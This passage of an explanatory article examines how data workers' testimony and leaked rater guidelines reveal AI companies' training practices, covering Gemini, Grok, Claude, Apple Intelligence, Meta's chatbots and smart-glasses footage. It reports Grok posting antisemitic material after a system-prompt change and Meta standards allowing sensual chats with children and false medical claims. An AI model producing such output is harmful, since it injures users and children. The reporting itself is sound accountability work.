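# Data workers as a source of information about AI companies

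## Who data workers are and what they can see

Data workers are people who label data, write or rate the answers of AI models, or moderate content for pay. Large AI developers depend on them, though few data workers are on a developer's payroll. They routinely read material that developers seldom publish, including instructions on what a chatbot should and should not write, samples of its output, and sometimes its users' conversations. Some have described this material to journalists, researchers, courts and legislators, and some have handed over copies. Worker disclosure is information about an AI company that outsiders get from data workers or their working documents. Company disclosure is what a company says about itself in model documentation, privacy policies and transparency reports.

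How much workers can add by disclosing what they know depends on which stage of model development they work on and what they see on their screens.

### Labellers, raters and moderators

Labellers attach descriptions to raw data so that a model can learn from it. In *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP dispatch published by Dawn, the Kenyan labeller Ephantus Kanyugi described zooming in on the wounds of dead people in crime-scene photographs and drawing outlines around them. According to *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025), some workers produce speech data by recording their voices, while others transcribe the recordings and mark the speaker's sentiment or background noise.

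Raters score or compare the outputs of a model or a search engine. Moderators decide whether content breaks the rules of a site or product. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* that platforms also use these decisions to train automated detection systems, which makes moderation a kind of labelling too.

In practice the jobs overlap. Of the 81 African data workers who answered a questionnaire from Pidoux and colleagues, 78 called themselves content moderators, and 18 of those also labelled data. Varsha Bansal described an American case in the Guardian in September 2025 (reposted by the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*). Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, took a job as a "writing analyst" and expected to write. Instead Sawyer rated summaries by Google's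 chatbot Gemini, then occasionally flagged violent and sexual material that Gemini had generated, and eventually did only that.

### From client to worker

The client is the company whose product the work is for, and the vendor is the outsourcing firm or platform that hires the workers. Google, for instance, gets raters from Accenture and Hitachi's subsidiary GlobalLogic, and used to get them from Appen. Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, recruits workers through its subsidiaries Outlier and Remotasks. Its clients have included OpenAI, Microsoft and the US Defense Department.

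Some vendors run offices with shifts and supervisors, and often these are call centres. Others are platforms, where people work from home as independent contractors and software assigns their tasks. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) lists Microworkers, UHRS, Appen and ClickWorker among the platforms that Egyptian workers use. Both arrangements appeal to clients for the same reason. According to *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, outsourcing lets AI producers benefit from the work without having to manage the workers, supervise them or set their wages.

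The chain also makes it hard for outsiders to find out who works for whom. Pidoux and colleagues identified 17 vendors connected with Africa, ten of them with active operations there, spread over 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Their clients are mostly North American and European. Company websites would not have been enough to identify them all, because the firms change names and some describe their business only as "call centre services". Contracts may call a worker a "customer service representative" when the job combines annotation, moderation and customer support. The researchers filled gaps in the vendor list with what former workers knew. Five of the paper's eight authors are members of the African Content Moderators Union who used to work for the vendors Sama or Majorel.

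### The workforce in 2026

Nobody has a reliable count of data workers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* gives a figure of 154 to 435 million online gig workers worldwide, but that range is wide and covers every kind of online gig work. Pidoux and colleagues knew of no official statistics for Africa.

The amount of expert work has clearly grown. As models improve, it takes more knowledge to judge their answers, so vendors now look for people who know chemistry, mathematics or a less common language. In October 2025 Outlier was listing work for biologists and Malay speakers, among others, at $30 to $50 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reported rates of $150 and beyond, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. These rates are the top of the market,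 and an advertised rate doesn't guarantee steady hours. According to Bianet, the people who take such work include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job in the evenings, and recent holders of advanced degrees who face a bad job market.

Mercor, a San Francisco vendor founded in 2023 by three 19-year-olds, has grown fastest from this demand. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reported in November 2026 that the company counts more than five million experts in its network. Earlier that year, Mercor said about 30,000 people work in a given week, so most of the network presumably has no work from the company in any one week. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and is seeking Chinese model developers as customers.

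Lower-paid data work still exists. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who works for five platforms, told AFP of earning between five and 25 US cents per task. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a median wage of $15 an hour among 160 data workers surveyed in the United States. The term "data workers" therefore covers people who do very different tasks, from drawing outlines in photographs to writing legal problems that a leading model cannot yet solve.

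### How a rating becomes training

A chatbot starts out as a model that has learned to continue text. To make it answer questions helpfully and decline some of them, developers train it further on human judgments. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps.

Raters compare answers. One GlobalLogic worker told Bansal that the screen showed a prompt, written by a user or a machine, and two responses. The rater picked the response that better fit the guidelines and marked any violations. Guidelines are written instructions from the client or vendor, and in this job they covered, among other things, whether an answer was true and whether it cited accurate sources. Other raters then judged the same case, and if they disagreed, they met to agree on a common rating.

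Second, the developer trains a separate model, the reward model, to predict such choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, *r*. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula gives a probability of 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by one point, and about 88% when A leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible.

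Third, the chatbot writes answers to many new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually penalize the chatbot for straying too far from the original model, since it can otherwise drift into odd text that the reward model overrates. No human needs to look at these answers, so a limited number of human comparisons can shape the chatbot's replies to prompts that no rater saw.

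The reward model learns the guidelines indirectly, from the choices of raters who have read them. Suppose the guidelines require raters to mark down any answer that gives a drug dose without a source. If the raters comply, such answers get low scores, and the chatbot learns to write fewer of them. Guidelines are therefore evidence of how the client *intends* a model to behave. They are weaker evidence of how it does behave, because hurried raters misapply rules, reward models generalise imperfectly, and other stages of training can counteract the effect of the ratings.

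Not every rating is used for training. Google told the Guardian that raters' scores are one of many data points it uses to measure how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". This wording allows for indirect influence, and the raters had no way to check the claim. If it is true of a given project, that project's guidelines still show the standard Google uses to measure its products, but they reveal less about training.

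Much of the newer expert work replaces the simple comparison with a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer must contain. A lawyer or a chemist writes a prompt that the current model gets wrong, then an ideal answer, then the rubric. A person or another model can grade new answers against the rubric, and the grade can serve as the reward. The expert writes part of the standard, so they know that part in detail.

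### What reaches the worker's screen

A rater sees the guidelines and their revisions, the prompts, and the model's answers, including some the public never sees. Most also see the time allowed for each task and their pay terms. Many projects have a chat channel where managers post instructions and colleagues ask questions, so a worker can learn how others interpret an unclear rule.

Some data workers see users' personal data. Four contract workers whom Meta had engaged through the platforms Outlier and Alignerr told Business Insider that the chats they reviewed included users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses (Fortune, 2025). They said unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar projects for other clients. Workers who move between clients can make such comparisons, which a single company's own publications cannot provide.

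Vendors commonly give each project a code name and refer to the customer only as "the client". Names like Nova or OpenAI's Project Lily do not reveal the product. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* notes that workers often do not know who they are labelling data for or what the labels are for. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, adds that they may not know whether a human or an AI agent checks their work. Workers who learn the client's name are usually barred from repeating it by a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). On public forums, some go further than the NDA requires and disguise the project's code name too, writing "Poe" when they mean a project called "Raven".

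Some data workers do know whose product they are working on, however. GlobalLogic's raters knew that they were working on Gemini. Of the 68 people who named their employers to Pidoux and colleagues, 15 ticked Facebook or Meta, and several of them also ticked a vendor. People who moderate Facebook posts or tag Instagram clips will almost certainly know which company the content belongs to. Code names hide more when the task is a chemistry problem or a pair of anonymous answers.

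Workers know much less about what happens after they press "submit". "We had no idea where it was going," the GlobalLogic rater said of the ratings. Workers also don't see how release decisions are made. In 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, suggested putting glue on pizza. A colleague on the same contract told Bansal that the raters were not really surprised, because they had seen a lot of "crazy stuff that probably doesn't go out to the public". The colleague could only guess at what reached the public. A rater can report that a model gave a bad answer on a certain day, but not whether the developer fixed the fault, or knew about it and released the model anyway.

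Workers also see little of what other teams do. One group writes rubrics, another grades them, and a third writes ideal answers. Members of each group can only guess at the size of the whole project, for instance from a team name that ends in "No. 133". Sudden pauses are just as hard to interpret. A client may stop a project to test how the last batch of data affected its model, because it has enough data, or because it has found a cheaper vendor, and often even the vendor's managers do not know which. A worker's account of why a project ended is therefore much less reliable than the same worker's account of its instructions.

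### Testimony, passed-on documents and open files

Worker disclosures reach the public in three forms, and they support different claims.

Testimony is what workers say or write from memory, in interviews, surveys, court filings or essays. AlgorithmWatch drew on more than 50 in-depth interviews, nearly all with people who trained language models. In an essay excerpted by Longreads, a screenwriter named Fowler described being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Testimony can cover things that no document records, such as how a manager reacted to a slow worker. It is also limited by what the worker could see, and someone who changes projects as often as Fowler did sees each one for only a few weeks.

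Workers pass on documents such as guidelines, contracts and screenshots. In 2023, Google contract workers complained to Bloomberg about their workload, and Bloomberg also obtained their instructions. The passage that OSNews quoted describes these as convoluted, with deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. The three-minute figure therefore doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But workers choose what to copy, and readers can seldom tell from a single document whether a later version replaced it.

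Outsiders can also read working files that a vendor leaves open, without any worker deciding to disclose them. Vendors must get instructions to thousands of remote contractors quickly, and the easy way is to share a document online. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept files on its clients' projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Such files can show a project more fully than any one worker's copies, because nobody selected them to make a point.

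## What leaked guidelines showed about how models are trained

Since 2023, journalists have seen guidelines for work on Gemini, Grok, Claude, Apple Intelligence and Meta's chatbots, plus some vendor documents that don't name a product. These documents vary a lot in how much they reveal about a finished model. This section starts with a change to Gemini's guidelines because both versions of the wording are public and Google responded in some detail.

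### Gemini raters and the skipping rule

Google did not always expect specialists to judge answers on specialist topics. In 2023, raters for Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini, sometimes had to grade answers using their own knowledge or a quick web search. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes the instruction "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one training example, contractors had to judge Bard's dosage advice for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

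Raters at GlobalLogic could skip prompts far outside their expertise until December 2024, when new internal guidance removed that option. TechCrunch saw the new guidance, and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* repeats TechCrunch's quotations from the old and new versions.

| | Old rule | New rule, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The rater lacks "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" | "please skip this task" | "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" |
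| What the rater does next | Moves on to another task | "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and adds a note about the missing knowledge |

Apparently, raters could still skip a task only if a large part of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and they needed to sign a consent form before evaluating it.

The change in the raters' instructions is well established. A rater with no medical training could previously skip a question about a rare disease, but now had to submit a rating with a note attached. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* reports that the directive came from Google and that GlobalLogic, the vendor, only passed it on. Android Authority and Engadget quote the old rule in the same words, but both rely on TechCrunch, so they count as one source. However, Google explained the new wording to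 Engadget and did not dispute it, which is better confirmation than a second leak would have been.

Critics inferred that Gemini would become less accurate, especially on subjects like health. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". The worry is reasonable, but it depends on three things that nobody outside Google knows. Non-experts would have to give worse ratings even on the parts they think they understand. Google would have to treat those ratings like an expert's, despite the notes. And the ratings would have to affect the model, or at least Google's decisions about it.

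An invented example shows how much this could matter if all of it were true. Suppose that doctors comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to a medical question pick the correct one 90% of the time, and laypeople pick it 60% of the time. In the usual formula for reward models, a 90% preference gives the correct answer a lead of about 2.2 points. If half of the ratings come from each group, the correct answer wins 75% of the comparisons and its lead shrinks to about 1.1 points. The chatbot would still learn to favour the correct answer, but less strongly. If laypeople were instead consistently misled by a confident wrong answer and picked the correct one just 10% of the time, their ratings would cancel out the doctors' and the reward model would learn no preference.

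Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, which it later repeated to the Guardian. A spokesperson added that the new wording shouldn't necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, since raters only rate the parts they understand. This is partly right, because anyone can see that a table is broken or that an answer ignores half of the question. However, people who know little about a subject are often bad at telling which parts of it they understand, and a note at the end doesn't fix that.

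Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week. It tests whether a model's answer is faithful to a text supplied with the question. A model could do well on it and still get a medical question wrong when it has no text to consult. A better test would compare Gemini's accuracy on specialist questions before and after the change. Even then, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the skipping rule, because Google previewed Gemini 2.0 in the same month.

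### Hateful and sexual content in Gemini's answers

The definition of a safety violation also changed. In the Guardian investigation of September 2025, Bansal described a document that GlobalLogic had sent to raters that April. Under the new guidelines, an answer that repeated hateful or sexually explicit material from the user's prompt was not a violation, as long as the model had not come up with the material itself. One rater remembered a stricter rule that barred Gemini from writing racial slurs at all.

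Google said its policies on *generating* hate speech had not changed. This is compatible with what the raters reported, since a company can relax its rule on repeating hate speech without changing its rule on generating it. There are also ordinary reasons to relax the rule on repetition, because a chatbot that can never repeat a slur can't translate an abusive message for the person who received it, or explain to a moderator why a post is offensive.

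The document shows that raters had to stop marking a certain kind of answer as unsafe. If developers trained on those marks, Gemini would no longer be penalized for repeating such material, but it would not be rewarded for it either. The document does not show whether the public version of Gemini then repeated more slurs. It is useful here mainly because it suggests testing for this, which outsiders could have done by giving Gemini the same prompts before and after April.

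### Scale AI's open documents

In June 2025, Business Insider found 85 open Google Docs containing thousands of pages about Scale's projects. Scale began to restrict access after the report, according to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025).

The Google material included at least seven manuals that Google had marked confidential. They covered what Google thought was wrong with Bard, particularly its trouble with complex questions, and how contractors should help fix it. The Meta files included audio clips of good and bad speech, and readers could infer from them how expressive Meta wanted its voice products to sound. Scale ran a project for xAI called Xylophone, with a list of 700 prompts meant to make xAI's chatbot better at conversation on subjects from plumbing to a zombie apocalypse.

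The leaked documents mostly describe a model's weaknesses and how the company wanted the model to improve. A manual about a weakness is strong evidence that the client believed the model had it, since companies don't usually pay to fix faults they don't see. This evidence goes out of date quickly, though. Bard's trouble with complex questions is weak evidence about the Gemini models that replaced it, and readers can't tell from a list of prompts whether the training worked.

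Scale also had guidelines for safety training data. To produce this data, people write requests that a model should refuse or treat with care, and then write a suitable answer or judge the model's own. A model needs such examples to learn its limits. The guidelines can look alarming out of context because they contain requests that the client wants its model to refuse. The more informative part is how they distinguish those requests from similar ones the model should answer.

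### Surge AI's safety guidance

A document from Surge AI, one of Scale's main competitors, contains many examples of such boundaries. Inc. found the 83-page "Updated Safety Guidance" in July 2025 through a public Google Docs link. It was meant for contractors who work through Surge's subsidiary DataAnnotation.Tech, and Surge took it offline after Inc. contacted the company.

Surge banned medical advice and wanted the chatbot to give a short disclaimer and refer the user to a professional. Surge had loosened its rules on many other subjects, and the introduction warned workers that if they kept marking harmless answers as unsafe, they might be "misreading the rules or overthinking it". Whether the chatbot should answer often depended on how the user phrased the request. It should refuse to tell someone how to break into an office building, but it could explain in general terms how burglars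 do it. It should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda, but it could tell a joke about gay people if the joke wasn't insulting.

These examples show how much judgment the work takes. They also show a weakness of the approach, since a burglar can rephrase a question too. Surge seems to have accepted that risk so that the chatbot could discuss crime at all, and limited the answer to a high-level explanation.

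Under another rule, workers had to mark claims that AI will take over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher in Paris who studies digital labour, told Inc. that this omission reflects a "techno-solutionist" way of thinking. That reads too much into a rule about labelling text. A chatbot's remark about an AI takeover doesn't endanger the reader the way instructions for a weapon might, so someone who takes the risk of a takeover very seriously could apply the same label.

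Surge told Inc. that the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". The first claim seems inconsistent with the document's last update, on 16 July 2024, only a year before Inc.'s report, though someone may have made a small edit to a much older file. The second claim is harder to judge, because a vendor can hire raters for its own research and give them instructions that look just like a client's. But the introduction addresses people who were marking chatbot answers at the time, so somebody was presumably using the rules.

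Neither claim affects the main limitation, which is that the document names no client. Surge has worked for Google and OpenAI, and Futurism's article on the document says Surge's contractors also train Anthropic's Claude, but this doesn't connect the rules to a particular chatbot. Nor would finding a chatbot that refuses to give medical advice, because any cautious developer might have written the same rule. So the guidance is evidence of how a large vendor thought about safety in 2024, but it provides almost no evidence about any finished model.

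### The website list for Claude

Another Surge file did name the client, Anthropic. Later in July 2025, Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet of websites that workers could and could not use when helping to fine-tune Claude. Surge had left it and other material on its work for Anthropic on Google Drive, again open to anyone with the link. According to the extracts in beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*, that work was meant to make Claude sound more human, avoid "offensive" statements and cite documents more accurately. Surge locked the files after Business Insider asked about them.

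The list of permitted sites has more than 120 entries, including Bloomberg, the New England Journal of Medicine and the US National Archives. Ten are US universities (Price, 2025, *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI*). Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports more than 50 barred sites, including the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, Reddit and Stanford University.

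The lists probably don't rank sources by trustworthiness, since Stanford was barred while Harvard and Yale were permitted. Tom's Guide guesses that the reason was licensing or copyright concerns, and mentions that Reddit was suing Anthropic over its use of data. That guess is sensible, but it doesn't explain the permitted sites very well. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar were all permitted, yet told Business Insider that they had no agreement letting Anthropic train on their data.

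Anthropic said that the vendor had created the list "without our involvement", that it had not known of the list until that day and that it could not validate the contents. Surge declined to comment on who had made the list and spoke only about its data security. If Anthropic's account is correct, a vendor can make consequential choices about a model's training material without the client knowing, and a reader can't treat the list as Anthropic's policy.

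In a note at the top of the spreadsheet, Surge AI (2025) told workers that these were only examples and that they always had to check a page on the project's live server, which took precedence over the list. The binding rule was therefore in software that has not leaked. It is unclear who decided what that software allowed. If Anthropic did, it controlled the sources even though it had never seen the spreadsheet, but if Surge did, Anthropic had delegated more than most of its users would expect.

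The list covers fine-tuning, the later stage in which people write and compare answers. It doesn't show which sites were used in pre-training, when a model learns from a far larger body of text. That text may well have included sites on the barred list, so the spreadsheet doesn't prove that Claude never learned from the New York Times.

### xAI's principles for Grok

It is clearer who wrote the Grok guidelines, because xAI employs many of its data workers, whom it calls tutors, directly rather than through a vendor. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* (February 2025) drew on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. Five of them said that new tutors had to review the main training document, and current employees said it was still in use early that year. xAI did not respond to requests for comment.

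xAI gave tutors ten principles for rating Grok's answers. Several are bland, such as being insightful and respecting human life. Others are more distinctive: Grok should not "moralize, preach, or judge", should not follow popular narratives uncritically, and should not impersonate Elon Musk unless a user asks it to. Tutors also had to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Grok was to avoid racism, Islamophobia, antisemitism and political or climate activism as subjects unless a user brought them up.

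The sample ratings reveal more than the principles because they show how xAI applied them. When a user asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people, Grok said yes, then added that racism is often systemic and that its effects on marginalised groups may differ. xAI rated this "a violation of our principles", saying the answer should have remained "a hard yes". In another sample, Grok listed what the US government was doing about the border, and xAI objected that the answer left out the government's critics. Yet xAI gave its top rating to Grok's description of the "one-drop rule" as an antiquated and simplistic way to define race.

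Four workers thought the training heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one spoke of building "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". The samples give that view some support, because xAI asked for neutrality in both objections above but was objecting to answers that a conservative reader would be more likely to dislike. A worker with earlier experience in the industry disagreed and called it "just very normal work". Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute pointed out that little was known about how OpenAI or Meta trained their chatbots on polarising issues, so a fair comparison was not possible at the time.

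xAI ran narrower projects too. For Project Aurora, which began in November 2024, tutors looked at hundreds of generated images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and Musk, eight per prompt, and picked at least two of the best. They were told that the images came from what users had asked for on X, in which case some of the political slant was the users' own. In a project on "political neutrality", tutors challenged Grok on subjects like feminism and socialism and taught it to be more open to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories.

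When Grok 3 came out in February 2025, users' complaints suggested that it had not turned out as xAI intended. The Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee described X users who felt that the bot was becoming more "woke" as it became more capable. Complaints on X are poor data, but they give some reason not to infer the chatbot's politics from the tutors' instructions.

The guidelines are also a poor explanation for Grok's best-known scandal. In July 2025, the chatbot published antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had just updated its public instructions to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Such instructions form a system prompt, which the model receives before every conversation. A company can rewrite it in minutes, without ratings or retraining. In *How do you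 stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, Snoswell distinguishes the system prompt from other ways to shape a chatbot, which include choosing pre-training data, fine-tuning with guidelines like those of the tutors, and filtering certain requests or answers. Snoswell considers the system prompt a likely key factor in the July posts. The tutors' work may have contributed, but the timing fits the prompt change much better.

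Models may not fully follow their developer's rules, even when the developer publishes those rules and wants them followed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. OpenAI can measure that gap, but a reader with a leaked copy of xAI's principles would have to test Grok to find out how closely it follows them.

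### Apple's two versions and Meta's standards

Apple also gave raters instructions on politics. In September 2025, Politico compared two versions of the guidelines for evaluating Apple's AI system, Apple Intelligence. One was in use from 2024 to early 2025, and Apple issued the other in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office. About 200 people applied them at the Barcelona office of the vendor TransPerfect.

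According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, Apple removed sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism" from its guidelines. It added diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Taiwan and other subjects to a list of sensitive topics that already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. It also gave raters more detail on how to handle questions about Trump, though it did not change how the model should ultimately behave towards him. His name appears eleven times in the new version, up from three.

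Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach or policy "completely false". TransPerfect's co-chief executive, Phil Shawe, said the firm had received more than 70 updates to the guidelines within a year and that none had changed any policy. Neither company denied the specific edits, so the dispute is about their significance. AppleInsider makes a good point in Apple's defence, which is that when Apple marks a topic as controversial, raters must look more closely at the context and evidence in an answer but don't have to prefer one side. The list would look the same whether a company added vaccines to please the president or because vaccines had become more controversial.

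Shawe's figure of more than 70 updates in a year also limits what can be concluded from comparing the two versions, which are probably part of a long series. Some of the differences may have appeared well before Trump took office, and only the versions in between could show which. The removal of the section on systemic racism is harder to explain as routine maintenance, but its date alone doesn't establish the motive.

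In August 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked copy of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages in which Meta defined what chatbot behaviour its staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. Meta did not contest the document. The standards permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children, false medical claims and racist pseudoscience, as long as the chatbot avoided certain language or added a disclaimer. Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, called documents like this some of the best documentation of how such systems can be expected to behave.

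Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, and Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Meta also said that it was revising the rules. The confirmation establishes who wrote the rules, which the Surge files leave open. The document doesn't prove what the chatbots did, because a standard for acceptable answers sets an outer limit and a model may stay well inside it. But the limit itself matters because the rules were so permissive. A rater who saw a chatbot flirt with a child could have passed the answer and still followed Meta's instructions.

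### What came out in 2026

The 2026 disclosures focus more on how developers teach models to do people's jobs than on what a chatbot may say. In March, Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT on everything from farming* (2026) used project documents to show how OpenAI's contractors wrote tasks based on real work in fields like animal husbandry, aviation and music composition. The contractors came from a range of occupations, and one said, "We all were aware that we were basically training AI to replace us."

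OpenAI and the vendor Handshake AI also asked contractors for real work from their past or current jobs. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which summarises a Wired report, says contractors had to upload the actual file, such as a spreadsheet, a presentation or a code repository, along with the original request, such as a manager's message. OpenAI preferred complex work that had taken a long time. It supplied a tool, "Superstar Scrubbing", to help contractors remove confidential and personal data, but this leaves much of the responsibility with people who may not know what their former employer considers confidential.

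Such instructions show what OpenAI wanted its agents to learn, and at what level of difficulty. A request paired with a finished product can be used to train a model or to test one by grading its attempt, and OpenAI wanted the material for both. Outsiders can't tell from the instructions how good the agents became, because that would require the test results, which contractors who upload files don't see.

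The largest exposure of 2026 was a theft in which hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that the vendor Mercor used. Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. By early April, Meta had suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the attack exposed training methods as well as personal data, and that a class action over it affects more than 40,000 people.

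No worker chose to disclose anything in the Mercor breach, and many workers may be among the victims. The breach is also a poor source of evidence about training, because Mercor's confirmation of it does not authenticate any particular file. A document that surfaces later under Mercor's name would still need confirmation from a client or a worker, or a matching second copy.

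## What workers revealed about access to user data

Data workers have disclosed that people at outsourcing firms watch users' recordings and read their chats. Companies usually mention human review in their terms, but the terms don't specify what reviewers see. Workers have provided those details, first about voice assistants and more recently about Meta's smart glasses and ChatGPT.

### Voice assistants in 2019

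In 2019, Bloomberg reported that subcontractors had heard intimate bedside conversations recorded by Amazon's Echo speakers, and the Guardian reported similar findings about Apple's assistant, Siri. These assistants are meant to start recording when someone says a phrase like "Hey Siri", but they sometimes start when nobody has said it. Developers who want to fix this need people to listen to the accidental recordings, which users didn't know they were making.

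After the Guardian's report, Apple made human review of Siri conversations opt-in, according to UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses*. Google instead lets Gemini users opt out, so people who never open their settings are included in Google's review but not in Apple's.

### What Sama's workers saw

Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley smart glasses have a camera and microphones, and the wearer can ask the chatbot Meta AI about whatever is in view. Meta sold more than seven million pairs of the Ray-Bans in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people*.

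The Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten and the Kenyan freelance journalist Naipanoi Lepapa investigated who looks at recordings from Meta's AI glasses. Their investigation was published on 27 February 2026, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*. The reporters interviewed 32 employees of the vendor Sama in Nairobi, who all spoke anonymously because they feared dismissal.

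*Shocking! Meta Ray-Ban AI Smart Glasses Users Are Being Watched Having Sex* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes ordinary labelling work in which some clips showed people on the toilet, undressing or having sex. Others showed bank cards, or pornography that a wearer was watching. Workers also read transcripts of conversations about crimes and protests. One worker said of the people in the videos that "if they knew, they wouldn't be recording". Some of those people weren't wearing the glasses. In one case, a pair left on a bedside table filmed the owner's partner.

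Only nine of the 32 interviewees annotated videos, images or audio for Meta's AI, and Ars Technica's *Workers report watching Ray-Ban Meta-shot footage of people using the bathroom* (2026) notes that some of the others worked on different projects. The reporters did not see the material or the area where people worked on it, so the evidence for what the clips contained is the testimony of a fairly small group.

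There are good reasons to believe the Sama workers. Former Meta employees in the United States, some of whom had reportedly watched live annotation, told the reporters that sensitive data isn't supposed to end up in training but sometimes does. They had never worked for Sama, so they had less reason to repeat a Sama worker's grievance. Meta confirmed that contractors review recordings but did not directly address whether intimate footage reached them.

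It is much less clear how common such clips were. Someone who labels thousands of images of kitchens and street signs will remember the ones of naked people, and may well overestimate how many there were. Only Meta, or a vendor with access to the whole queue, could count the clips.

Accounts also differ on whether Meta tried to hide people's identities. The Next Web reported that nobody anonymised the footage before review. That is probably wrong, because Meta, its former employees and Sama's workers all described an automatic filter, which Meta said blurs faces and licence plates. The former employees said the blurring sometimes fails, particularly in difficult light, and the workers said other intimate details stay visible. Even a face filter that worked perfectly wouldn't hide a naked body or the number on a bank card.

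The reporters themselves visited ten shops in Gothenburg and Stockholm that sold the glasses, and in several the staff didn't know where the data went. One salesperson said that nothing was shared with Meta. The reporters then analysed the traffic from the Meta AI app and found that the phone was in constant contact with Meta's servers. This refutes the salesperson's claim, but it doesn't show what the phone sent or whether a person later looked at it.

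### Which recordings reach reviewers

Many news accounts gave the impression that workers in Nairobi could watch anything the glasses filmed. UploadVR, a publication that covers headsets and smart glasses, distinguishes between the camera's ordinary use and its use by Meta AI:

| What happens | Where the recording goes | Can a reviewer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer takes an ordinary photo or video | To the wearer's phone | No |
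| The wearer asks Meta AI about something in view | To Meta, as a still image | Yes, in a portion of cases |
| The glasses wrongly detect "Hey Meta" and take a picture | To Meta, as a still image | Yes, in a portion of cases |
| The wearer holds a continuous conversation through Live AI, a feature available in the US and Canada | To Meta, sometimes with video clips | Yes, in a portion of cases |

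Accidental pictures became more likely in late 2024. Until then, wearers had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me" before a question to make the AI use the camera. Meta then updated the AI to detect when a question needed a picture, so wearers could simply ask "what kind of plant is this?" This also meant that a misheard phrase in a bedroom could trigger the camera.

This explains the still images well, but it explains the videos only if they came from Live AI sessions in North America, or if Meta collects video in some way UploadVR didn't know about. UploadVR doesn't attribute its statement about ordinary photos and videos to anyone. However, the plaintiffs in the American lawsuit against Meta seem to accept a similar distinction, since their complaint about bystanders concerns data that Meta gathers "when the Glasses are in AI mode".

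Sources also disagree about whether users consented. *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) attributes the footage to users who opted into sharing data for AI training, and The Next Web describes Meta's policy the same way. But UploadVR reports that Meta AI has no opt-out. The Decoder suggests how both accounts could have arisen. Under Meta's privacy policy, the company stores voice recordings for product improvement only with the user's active consent. But the assistant has to process speech, text, images and sometimes video to work. Users can't turn this processing off, and Meta's terms allow the company to share the data with third parties.

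Meta's wording fits UploadVR's version better. A spokesperson said in September that "if you use Meta AI, we may review that data", without mentioning further permission. Wearers can apparently avoid review only by not using the AI, which isn't a choice for someone who activates it by accident.

### Meta's reply, two regulators and a lawsuit

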